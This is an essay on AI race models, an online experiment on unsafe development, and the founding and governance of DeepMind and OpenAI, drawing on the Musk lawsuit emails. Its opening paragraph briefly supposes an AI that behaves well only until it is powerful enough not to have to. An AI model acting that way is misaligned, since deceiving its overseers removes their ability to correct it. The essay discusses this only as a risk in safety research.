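The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that an AI may have to be safe in some respects before it can be useful in the real world. The objection is plausible for ordinary faults. A coding assistant that deletes its customers' files is both unsafe and hard to sell, so its makers would want to fix it anyway. The objection is less convincing for a machine that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer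 has to, because that fault doesn't hurt the team until after it has won. This was Yudkowsky's worry about Hibbard's proposal.

The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The model also has no customers, since the teams earn nothing before the finish. Writers in 2019 argued that markets, law and cooperation could all reward safety. By then, two groups of modellers had started adding money and rules to the race model.

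### Adding money and rules

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, the economists Naudé and Dimitri (2018) asked who would enter the race. They modeled it as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. A team's chance of winning depends on its share of total spending, the difficulty of the research, and a ceiling set by its own technology. Naudé and Dimitri first assumed that each team tries to maximize its chance of winning while avoiding an expected financial loss.

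Suppose two teams compete for a prize worth $100 billion. The research is equally hard for both, but the stronger team has at most a 50% chance of success and the weaker at most 40%. Each team's chance is its maximum multiplied by the team's own spending, divided by the sum of both teams' spending and $10 billion. The stronger team will then spend $40 billion, which gives it a 40% chance of the prize and an expected profit of zero. The weaker team stays out because it would lose money on average, whatever it spent. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that only the most competitive teams would take part, and thought that perhaps half a dozen in the world could.

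The result changes if the stronger team tries to maximize profit. It spends less, so the weaker team enters the race. In this example, the stronger team spends $8 billion, a fifth of what it would spend if it wanted victory above all. The weaker team spends $22 billion and is more than twice as likely to win (22% against 10%). But the stronger team's lower spending lets in a rival, and Armstrong and colleagues had found that more rivals usually mean more danger. Naudé and Dimitri took that link from the earlier paper because their own equations contain no safety level.

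They thought a ban on AGI research was infeasible and looked for ways to change the payoffs instead. One was a tax on the winner that would rise with the unfriendliness of its AGI, up to 100% for the worst kind. In the example above, an expected tax of 80% would be enough to make even the stronger team give up. They also wanted governments to order a friendly AGI through public procurement, which they said would come close to nationalising it. Finally, they proposed second prizes for advanced systems short of AGI. These would raise the quality of research, but also make AGI more likely and public control of it more urgent.

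A government would have to measure friendliness well enough to set the tax rate, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect the tax. The threat of the tax could still deter teams, but only those that expect to survive their own mistakes. Procurement avoids the collection problem because the buyer can impose conditions during the work.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues added customers and a crude regulator. The race takes many rounds. The teams share some income from the market in each round, and whoever finishes first gets a much larger prize. A safe team pays a cost every round and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves faster, say at 1.5, but it risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. It may also get caught and earn nothing that round. The teams are simulated, and they tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.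 Some always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

When the finish is near, the final prize outweighs everything else, and the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. Two unsafe teams finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so as a pair they do better by being safe only if the risk is above 33% (1 − 1/1.5). But each team also gains by outrunning a safe rival, so safety doesn't spread through the population until the risk is above 78%. Han and colleagues called the range from 33% to 78% the dilemma zone. Regulation helps there because the teams end up unsafe even though they would all be better off safe. Above 78% they choose safety without regulation, and below 33% a rule that forced them to be safe would leave them worse off. The dilemma zone grows with more than two teams, since one unsafe team is enough to beat the safe ones.

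When the finish is far away, market income matters more than the prize, and safe strategies usually win. Speed brings the final prize sooner, but in any one round it only gets a team a larger share of the same market. This supports the case for labs that sell products along the way, at least if their customers or a regulator can catch them cutting corners. Teams in this version can even be too cautious, playing safe when they would earn more by taking risks.

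"Better off" here refers only to the teams in the race, because Han and colleagues measured welfare by the teams' average payoff. In their main model a setback hurts only the team that caused it, and in an extension the racers share the damage. Neither version counts harm to the public. A risk of 30% falls in what they called the innovation zone, where speed benefits the teams, but nobody would accept those odds if the setback were a catastrophe for the public. Their warning against needless regulation therefore applies much better to ordinary product failures than to the disasters that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

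### Testing the race on people

All of these results come from assumptions about how teams behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race online for small sums of money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, helped fund both this experiment and the 2019 model.

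The software paired participants, who each played a company in a technological race. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it. The winner then risked a setback that would take away everything they had earned in the race. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to 60% for some participants and 90% for others.

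Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90%, but the data did not support it. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time with the 60% maximum and 56.4% of the time with the 90% maximum. Their attitude to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand by having them choose between gambles, didn't predict their choices either.

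At the 90% maximum risk, two players who always chose safe development could expect about 59 points each, compared with about 7 each if they never did. A third group, added after the first results came in, faced a maximum risk of only 10% and chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time. Risk therefore seemed to matter a little when the difference was large, although this comparison was not part of the original plan.

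The clearest other pattern the researchers found in the 338 participants they analysed was that people tended to answer an unsafe move with an unsafe move. In one of their regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This fits the dynamic in the Oxford model, in which each team cuts its precautions because the other has. In the preregistered version of the analysis, however, the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

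The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In the two most complete regressions, being behind was associated with more unsafe choices, but only after both players had chosen safe development. The result was significant in one regression (p = 0.048) but not the other (p = 0.113). These patterns came from searching the data, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

The experiment also didn't test whether competition makes people reckless, because everyone had a rival and the same incentive to beat them. Testing that would require a comparison group whose members worked alone or got part of the prize when their opponent won. The shared prize would directly test the effect of enmity. A setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, so participants could stay safe by losing, whereas a disaster in the Oxford model ruins everyone. The participants were members of the public playing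 for a couple of pounds, while a lab's directors have staff, lawyers and months to think.

### Building it for everyone

Bostrom discussed the race as part of a larger argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which was mostly about how to control a machine far cleverer than its makers. The book also considered what would happen if they did control it. One project might then gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. A small group that controlled a superintelligence could use it for its own benefit alone. He therefore proposed the common good principle, that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

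The principle defines the machine's purpose but not who should build it, so a company, a charity or a government could adopt it. Hibbard would have expected the company to choose profit anyway. Bostrom hoped that developers might adopt the principle voluntarily at first, and that law could give it more weight later.

He also argued that the builders should collaborate. Projects that worked together would be less rushed, could spend more on safety and share what they learned about it, and would have less reason to fight. Collaboration would also make the gains more likely to reach many people. He thought those gains could be so large that a builder would give up little by sharing them.

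The Oxford model shows how the two proposals fit together. If every team expects a good share of the benefits whoever wins, a rival's success is worth nearly as much as its own, and e is low. With a gap of 0.2, the leader takes every precaution once e falls to 0.2, so the losers need only something they value at 80% of winning, which can be less than an equal share. A small fraction of an enormous fortune might be enough for people who mainly want long, healthy and comfortable lives, but it would not be enough for people who want power or glory, or whose country fears domination by the winner.

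A lab that adopts the common good principle also makes the race safer only if its rivals believe it will share, because a team's enmity depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In 2014 a lab could promise future riches to humanity without giving up anything it had, so a rival had little reason to rely on the promise. A full merger avoids this problem by leaving nobody to race against, but it replaces several projects that could check one another with a single one. The partners would then need some way to hold the merged project to the principle after it succeeded.

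## DeepMind's sale and OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit, 2010 to 2017

While Bostrom was writing about how AGI developers might commit themselves to the common good, the founders of two labs were trying to do it. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 on the condition that Google accept limits on how it used their technology. OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit in 2015, largely because they didn't want Google to build AGI first.

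### DeepMind's bargain with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Marcus Hutter, and in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong he ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. Some of the early investors also had ties to groups concerned with AI risk. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and Thiel was one of the Institute's main donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, said he invested to keep an eye on the technology, not for the return.

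Google bought all of DeepMind in January 2014, for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million. After the sale, shareholders who worried about the company's mission no longer had shares with which to protect it. The founders got Google to promise that it would keep their technology out of military use and set up an ethics board. Google never published the names of the board's members. Later accounts describe a meeting of the board at SpaceX in 2015 that Musk attended, and by the end of that year he was co-chair of OpenAI, a rival lab.

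In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine from *The Economist*, that the founders also had an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. In principle this is a stronger safeguard than a public benefit corporation offers, because the owner would lose control of its most valuable asset. But the safeguard would take effect only after somebody decided that a system counted as AGI, and outsiders who haven't seen the terms can't tell who would decide, or who could sue if Google refused to hand the system over.

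DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the talks had failed. The founders had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI, and Google had turned them down.

After the sale, DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. They could no longer refuse to sell, only threaten to leave, and they needed Google's money. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, estimated in January 2018 that DeepMind had cost about $250 million to run in 2016, not counting computing. That was a little over 1% of the profit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and far more than OpenAI was raising from donors.

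### A nonprofit to get there before Google

Karpathy's estimate is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages that became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. The record has gaps because each side had reasons to release messages that helped its case and the founders discussed a good deal by phone, but it still shows what they told one another before the lawsuit.

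Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk in May 2015 that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, somebody other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would own the technology on the world's behalf.

Altman's plan of June 2015 addressed the conflict between mission and profit by giving researchers shares in Y Combinator's startups. They could still get rich, but their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". A researcher who held back a system for another six months of safety tests would lose no money. Five people would govern the foundation and decide what was good for the world when this wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, all of them technology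 entrepreneurs. In November he added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, but the public announcement didn't mention such a rule.

Musk questioned OpenAI's structure three weeks before its launch. He thought that paying people in Y Combinator stock made their incentives less clear, and that an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. Altman went ahead with the nonprofit.

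As a nonprofit, OpenAI still had to compete with companies for researchers. It first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year. On the morning OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make them "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000. According to Brockman, Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of the researchers about $1.25 million a year. Many people accepted large pay cuts for the mission, which is some evidence that the nonprofit structure helped with recruiting. But in January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay.

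Microsoft's first offer, in September 2016, also came with conditions. It would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI evaluated Microsoft's software and helped promote it. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous". Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement, so OpenAI could still refuse terms it disliked, at least while its needs were small.

OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind mostly because of who would hold the power. Musk told Brockman in February 2016 that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever and Brockman later agreed with him that Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship". They didn't explain in the emails what Hassabis had done to justify this fear. Their enmity, in the Oxford model's sense, was high, although none of it came from a hope of profit. It led them to add another team to the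 race.

### The billion dollars

OpenAI announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever the others didn't give.

In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post written after Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) said that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, a total of roughly $135 million, or less than a seventh of the commitment. Musk says he gave about $38 million, around 60% of the early funding, according to China Daily (2026). That share implies early funding of only about $63 million, so the two accounts are compatible if most of the other donations came later.

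The shortfall didn't break a public timetable, since the announcement said OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money wouldn't yet make it move faster. At that rate, the full billion would have lasted more than six years. If the donors had paid in full, OpenAI might therefore have continued as a nonprofit for some time, though the donations wouldn't have covered the $10 billion its founders thought they would eventually need.

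### How open should it be?

The announcement also said that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. In March 2016, when a fact-checker from *Wired* asked about the reasoning behind this openness, Brockman drafted an answer saying that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they "could keep any one bad actor in check". The founders also saw publishing as a way to avoid the concentrated power they feared from DeepMind.

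Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected within a week of the launch in a post called *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because the main danger would then be one owner keeping it to himself. But if AI could improve very suddenly, and a safe system took longer to build than an unsafe one, publishing would help careless developers most. For example, if a careful team needed two more years, one of them for safety work, and a careless team was three years behind, publishing everything would let the careless team skip the safety work and finish in one year.

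An acquaintance of Musk's sent him the post in January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to the other founders. Sutskever replied within the hour that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk wrote back that he agreed.

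This was not entirely a secret plan to become less open. Brockman's draft for *Wired* also said that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology, and the founding announcement qualified its commitment to sharing AI. The copy that Conn republished that day in *OpenAI Announced* (2015) said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. By June 2026, the version on OpenAI's site read "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without "safely". It is unclear when or why the wording changed. The founders did not disclose that openness was partly a way to attract staff.

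The exchange also weakens one of Musk's later claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he says he donated on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. He may still have set the open-source condition, but his "Yup", a few weeks after the launch, was an agreement that OpenAI need not always share its science.

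Bostrom examined the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness was mostly good in the short term because it spread useful technology quickly. The longer-term effects depend on what a lab shares. If it publishes its safety methods, rivals can become safer without catching up in other respects. If it states its goals openly, rivals may have less reason to fear its success. But publishing code and scientific results could bring the leading projects closer together just before one of them finishes, and then none could take a precaution that caused a delay without falling behind.

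The race model gives some idea of the size of this effect. With a gap of 0.2 between the two best teams and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 60%. If shared code shrinks the gap to 0.05, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Openness might also build trust, but enmity would have to fall all the way to 0.125 just to bring the risk back to 60%. (These are the model's units, and nobody knows how much a real lab narrows the gap by publishing a paper.)

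Bostrom also pointed out that the answer depends on whose welfare counts. If openness makes AI arrive sooner, people alive today gain, because many of them would otherwise die before they could benefit from it. Future generations lose little by waiting and would probably prefer the extra time for safety work. People who agree about the effects of publishing could therefore disagree about whether to publish because they weigh the interests of these groups differently.

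Karpathy raised a more commercial objection in January 2018. He warned Musk that Google could easily copy any published advance and run it at a scale OpenAI couldn't match, so open research might just be helping Google "for free". If he was right, openness mainly benefited whoever owned the most computers, rather than spreading power evenly.

### The price of computers

The founders' views on computing had changed a good deal by then. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that large clusters of computers mattered less. Many of the AGI researchers surveyed in 2009 held a similar view. In June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A large cluster had once let Google run more experiments than a university, but not bigger ones. Now researchers could join hundreds of chips together for a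 single experiment, and the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger than before.

In July Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he expected the hardware for AGI to cost less than $10 billion in total. Hibbard had guessed $5 billion in 2003. Sutskever's email shows what the founders believed, but it is weaker evidence of what AGI required. In the same email he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, and that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool an AI) by the end of August.

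The next day, Brockman reported that Musk had said the nonprofit was definitely the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July, Brockman set out the path he thought they must take: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and eventually a government project.

### Who would control the company

By September 2017 the founders largely agreed on forming a company and were arguing over who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to messages between Brockman and Musk's liaison Shivon Zilis, to hold between 50% and 60% of the shares. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) also reproduces a tax record for Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, a public benefit corporation that OpenAI says Musk's wealth manager registered for him on 15 September.

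Musk described his plan for the board in an email of 13 September. He could appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 or 16 members and his four seats would then carry at most a third of the votes. But under his rules a new director could join only if all but one of the directors agreed, so Musk's appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept him in control for as long as he wanted. He thought this hardly mattered, since in his experience good directors were reasonable and close votes almost never happened.

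On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wanted to work with Musk so much, they said, that they would give up shares and make themselves easy to fire. But they objected that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how much control meant to him. They thought it made no sense to found a lab to prevent a dictatorship and then give one man the means to become a dictator. They also objected to buying a chip company through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to maximise shareholders' returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

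Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had thought their shares were good enough, so they hadn't pressed Musk on control. The company had no product, investors or agreed shareholdings, yet the prospect of future shares had distracted two people who cared about the mission from the question of who would control AGI in the long term. This is better evidence for the danger of profit than anything in the race models, although it is one case, and they noticed the problem in time to stop.

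Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He said they could leave and start something else or carry on with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a startup. Altman wrote back, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" (The court copy dates this to the next morning, while OpenAI's post gives it the same time as Musk's reply.) On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee it.

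The for-profit plan of 2017 failed because the four men disagreed about who would control the company, and OpenAI stayed a nonprofit by default. All four had been willing to form a company, and none had insisted on keeping OpenAI a charity.

### What Brockman wrote in his notes

Brockman's private notes became the most disputed documents in the lawsuit. Musk's lawyers quoted short phrases from them. OpenAI responded in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) with commentary and longer extracts of its own choosing.

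In one case, the longer extract clearly helps OpenAI. Musk's filing quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. But in the notes of that September call, he asks how to move from a nonprofit to something that is essentially philanthropic "and is B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a public benefit corporation or an ordinary company. He still wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form" and worried about losing the "moral high ground".

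Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017 are harder for OpenAI to explain. He wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", and that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", since they still wanted the for-profit, only without him. He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

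OpenAI says in its commentary that Musk and his staff knew about this preference, that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms, and that nobody lied. The notes partly support this, because Brockman wrote the line about a lie as his reason for not making a promise. They fit less well with the claim that Musk knew, because Brockman worried that same day that he had not been honest with him. Musk had already received the assurances of late September by then.

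In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the question of whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust "a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. In January 2026 she let the case go to trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) quotes her order, in which she wrote that a reader could take Brockman's notes to suggest that he intended to deceive. She was ruling on what a jury might reasonably conclude and did not find that he had deceived anyone.

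Brockman had also written, in a 2017 entry, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion when he testified in May 2026. In his deposition, he admitted that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation that "definitely mattered" to him, according to *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). But he also believed that OpenAI needed billions of dollars it couldn't raise as a charity, so this doesn't prove that he chose the for-profit to get rich. Because both motives favored the for-profit, an outsider can't tell which one decided the matter, and Brockman himself may not know.

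### Musk leaves

Through the autumn, the founders tried to work out how much money a nonprofit could raise. In September, Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever thought it could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. According to Brockman's notes from November, Musk told them that nobody would give the sums they wanted and that donors would be scared off by the figure of $10 billion. He complained that he had ended up giving 70% of the cash and that some of the people named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing.

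In January 2018 the founders considered selling a new digital currency to the public. Members of OpenAI's safety team worried about unintended effects. OpenAI says that Musk first agreed to the sale and then changed his mind. The emails show only that he agreed to let Altman consult the staff, and that ten days later he refused to support the sale because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility.

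That same day, 31 January, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with a plan to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and to build custom chips and a huge data centre. He reported an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. He wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty was to humanity. He added that it must be willing to lose a race rather than destroy the world by cutting corners: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Less than three months earlier, he had noted that he truly wanted the company. He may have changed his mind, or been telling Musk what he thought Musk wanted to hear.

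Karpathy doubted that either form would work. He thought donations couldn't reach Google's scale, and a company would need years to build a product, while its investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". He thought OpenAI's most promising option was to attach itself to Tesla and use the revenue from self-driving cars. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever, calling it "exactly right". The plan would have put the lab under Musk's control, inside an ordinary listed company with the duty to shareholders that they had objected to in September.

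They declined. Musk left the board in February 2018 to pursue AI at Tesla, and by late March Altman was working on an investment with a capped return.

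## The governance field, its funders and its ties to the labs, 2014 to 2020

Holden Karnofsky already had a seat on the OpenAI nonprofit's board when its founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit company. He ran Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a San Francisco grant-maker that had promised OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy also paid many of the researchers who studied AI labs from the outside, so it is fair to question how independent of the labs they were.

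### From scattered authors to a field

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had published the race model, started small. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its longest-serving researchers, recalled that Bostrom, the director, had only three salaried researchers in the early years. From 2005 to 2016 the Oxford Martin School supplied 60% of the institute's money, the reinsurance company Amlin 20%, and private donors the rest. Amlin funded research into whether insurers using the same catastrophe models might all make the same mistake. Sandberg admitted that staff sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills. Funders therefore influenced what the institute studied, without having to dictate its conclusions, long before there was much money for AI.

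AI became a main topic at the institute around 2011. The field has had contact with the AGI labs almost since the labs began. Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, spoke at the institute's first AI conference in January 2011, where attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

The field still had very little money in 2015. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, reported in its overview *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI each had about $1 million a year. Google had recently paid at least $400 million for DeepMind.

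The Future of Life Institute, which volunteers led by the physicist Max Tegmark had started in 2014, did much to change this. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers, company founders and risk researchers together in Puerto Rico. All three of DeepMind's founders signed the open letter that followed, which called for more research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then gave the institute $10 million for grants, and more than 300 applicants requested a total of nearly $100 million. GiveWell wasn't sure how many of the signatories actually worried about losing control of AI, since the letter covered many subjects and didn't call for anyone to stop doing anything.

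The institute held a second meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The meeting produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of attendees. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that the prosperity AI created should benefit all of humanity, and the last was very close to Bostrom's common good principle. Hassabis and Sutskever both endorsed the list. But there was no penalty for breaking the principles, and none of them dealt with who should own a lab or whom its directors should answer to.

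The main organisations, with the people who started or first led them, were these:

| Organisation | Began | People | Size or money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | $1.2 million in revenue in 2014 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | About 40 staff just before the pandemic |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | A handful of researchers |
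| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | New and without a published budget in 2015 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark | $10 million from Musk in 2015 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), Cambridge | 2016 | Stephen Cave | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2016 | Allan Dafoe | 9 core researchers in 2020 |
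| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | 2019 | Jason Matheny | $55 million from Open Philanthropy |

These organisations overlapped a good deal, but they wanted to persuade different people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, was an administrator at the Oxford institute before becoming CSER's founding executive director. Baum's institute studied AGI projects one by one, and later published two surveys of them. CSET advised the American government on technology and security, and Matheny had previously run the US intelligence services' research agency.

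GovAI did the most to make AI governance a subject in its own right. By GovAI's account, Dafoe, a political scientist, founded it at Yale in 2016, and it became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018. Sandberg dates the Oxford programme to 2017, when Dafoe joined the institute there. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen" people. In 2021 the group left Oxford to become an independent nonprofit, and Ben Garfinkel took over as director.

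GovAI left Oxford to escape the university's bureaucracy. Sandberg wrote that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the Future of Humanity Institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. From 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds, and the institute closed in April 2024. A university can protect researchers from commercial pressure, but Oxford also controlled whether these researchers could spend money they already had.

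### What Dafoe asked about firms

Dafoe's research agenda of August 2018 set out the problems he thought the field should work on. He used the profit motive partly as an analogy, arguing that making an AI pursue what people really want is like writing laws under which companies that pursue profit also do some good. His examples of failure were Enron's accounting, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the blood-testing company Theranos, and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. These failures happened even though the companies employed people with common sense and regulators were about as clever as the people they regulated. A powerful AI might have no common sense and be far cleverer than its regulators.

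He also asked how much safety would cost and whether companies would have reason to pay for it. For a system that costs $1 billion to develop, he called the safety problem easy if solving it would add $10 million to $100 million, medium if it would add up to another $1 billion, and hard if it would add more. He thought people who expected a medium problem disagreed mainly about incentives. Some believed companies already had good reason to be safe, just as bridge builders have good reason to build bridges that stay up. Others thought customers, courts and regulators would give companies a reason after a few accidents. Dafoe noted that this works only if recoverable accidents come before an unrecoverable one. Still others expected humanity to muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. The pessimists thought that the desire for profit and power, together with overconfidence, would make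 developers too impatient to get safety right.

In discussing how to share the gains from AI, Dafoe asked whether governments could tax the largest AI companies at all. Countries might compete to offer the lowest taxes if these companies could easily move, and he asked whether a worldwide tax system could prevent this. He also suggested getting people to promise to share future wealth while nobody knows who will have it. A company that promised in 2018 to give away half of any annual profit above $1 trillion would give up very little, because it would probably never earn that much and could easily do without the extra money if it did. Dafoe and his colleagues developed this idea into the Windfall Clause.

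More of Dafoe's agenda is about states than about firms. It has nearly seven pages on international security and fewer than three on the international economy, and even there most of the questions concern what countries would do to help their own companies. Dafoe gave security more space because he thought it would probably matter more than economics once AI offered a military advantage. Under the heading of control, he asked how a state might close off AI research and gain control over AI companies. No heading covers a lab's ownership or legal form, though he did suggest protecting whistleblowers and giving AI scientists a say in decisions. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, an earlier outline of the same research, likewise singled out an international arms race as the thing to avoid.

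Others in the field had the same priorities. Foresight Institute asked past participants in its workshops what its 2018 meeting should cover, and 72% chose coordination, especially between the great powers. The summary of that meeting recommended non-binding measures for private companies: cooperative public statements, joint research and leading by example.

Dafoe may turn out to be right about the long run. If governments take over AGI development, as Hibbard expected and as Brockman had assumed in his plan of July 2017, a lab's legal form will matter only until they do. But the question of legal form came up before any such takeover, when OpenAI announced its company for investors less than seven months after Dafoe published the agenda. Researchers who had followed the agenda's headings would have had little reason to study such structures.

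### The grant and the board seat

In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

The two organisations were already close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Amodei had been a scientific adviser to it since at least 2015, before he joined OpenAI. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had first wanted as one of the people governing OpenAI. The disclosure helped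 readers judge the grant, but Karnofsky, who would oversee safety at OpenAI, still had strong personal ties to people who worked there.

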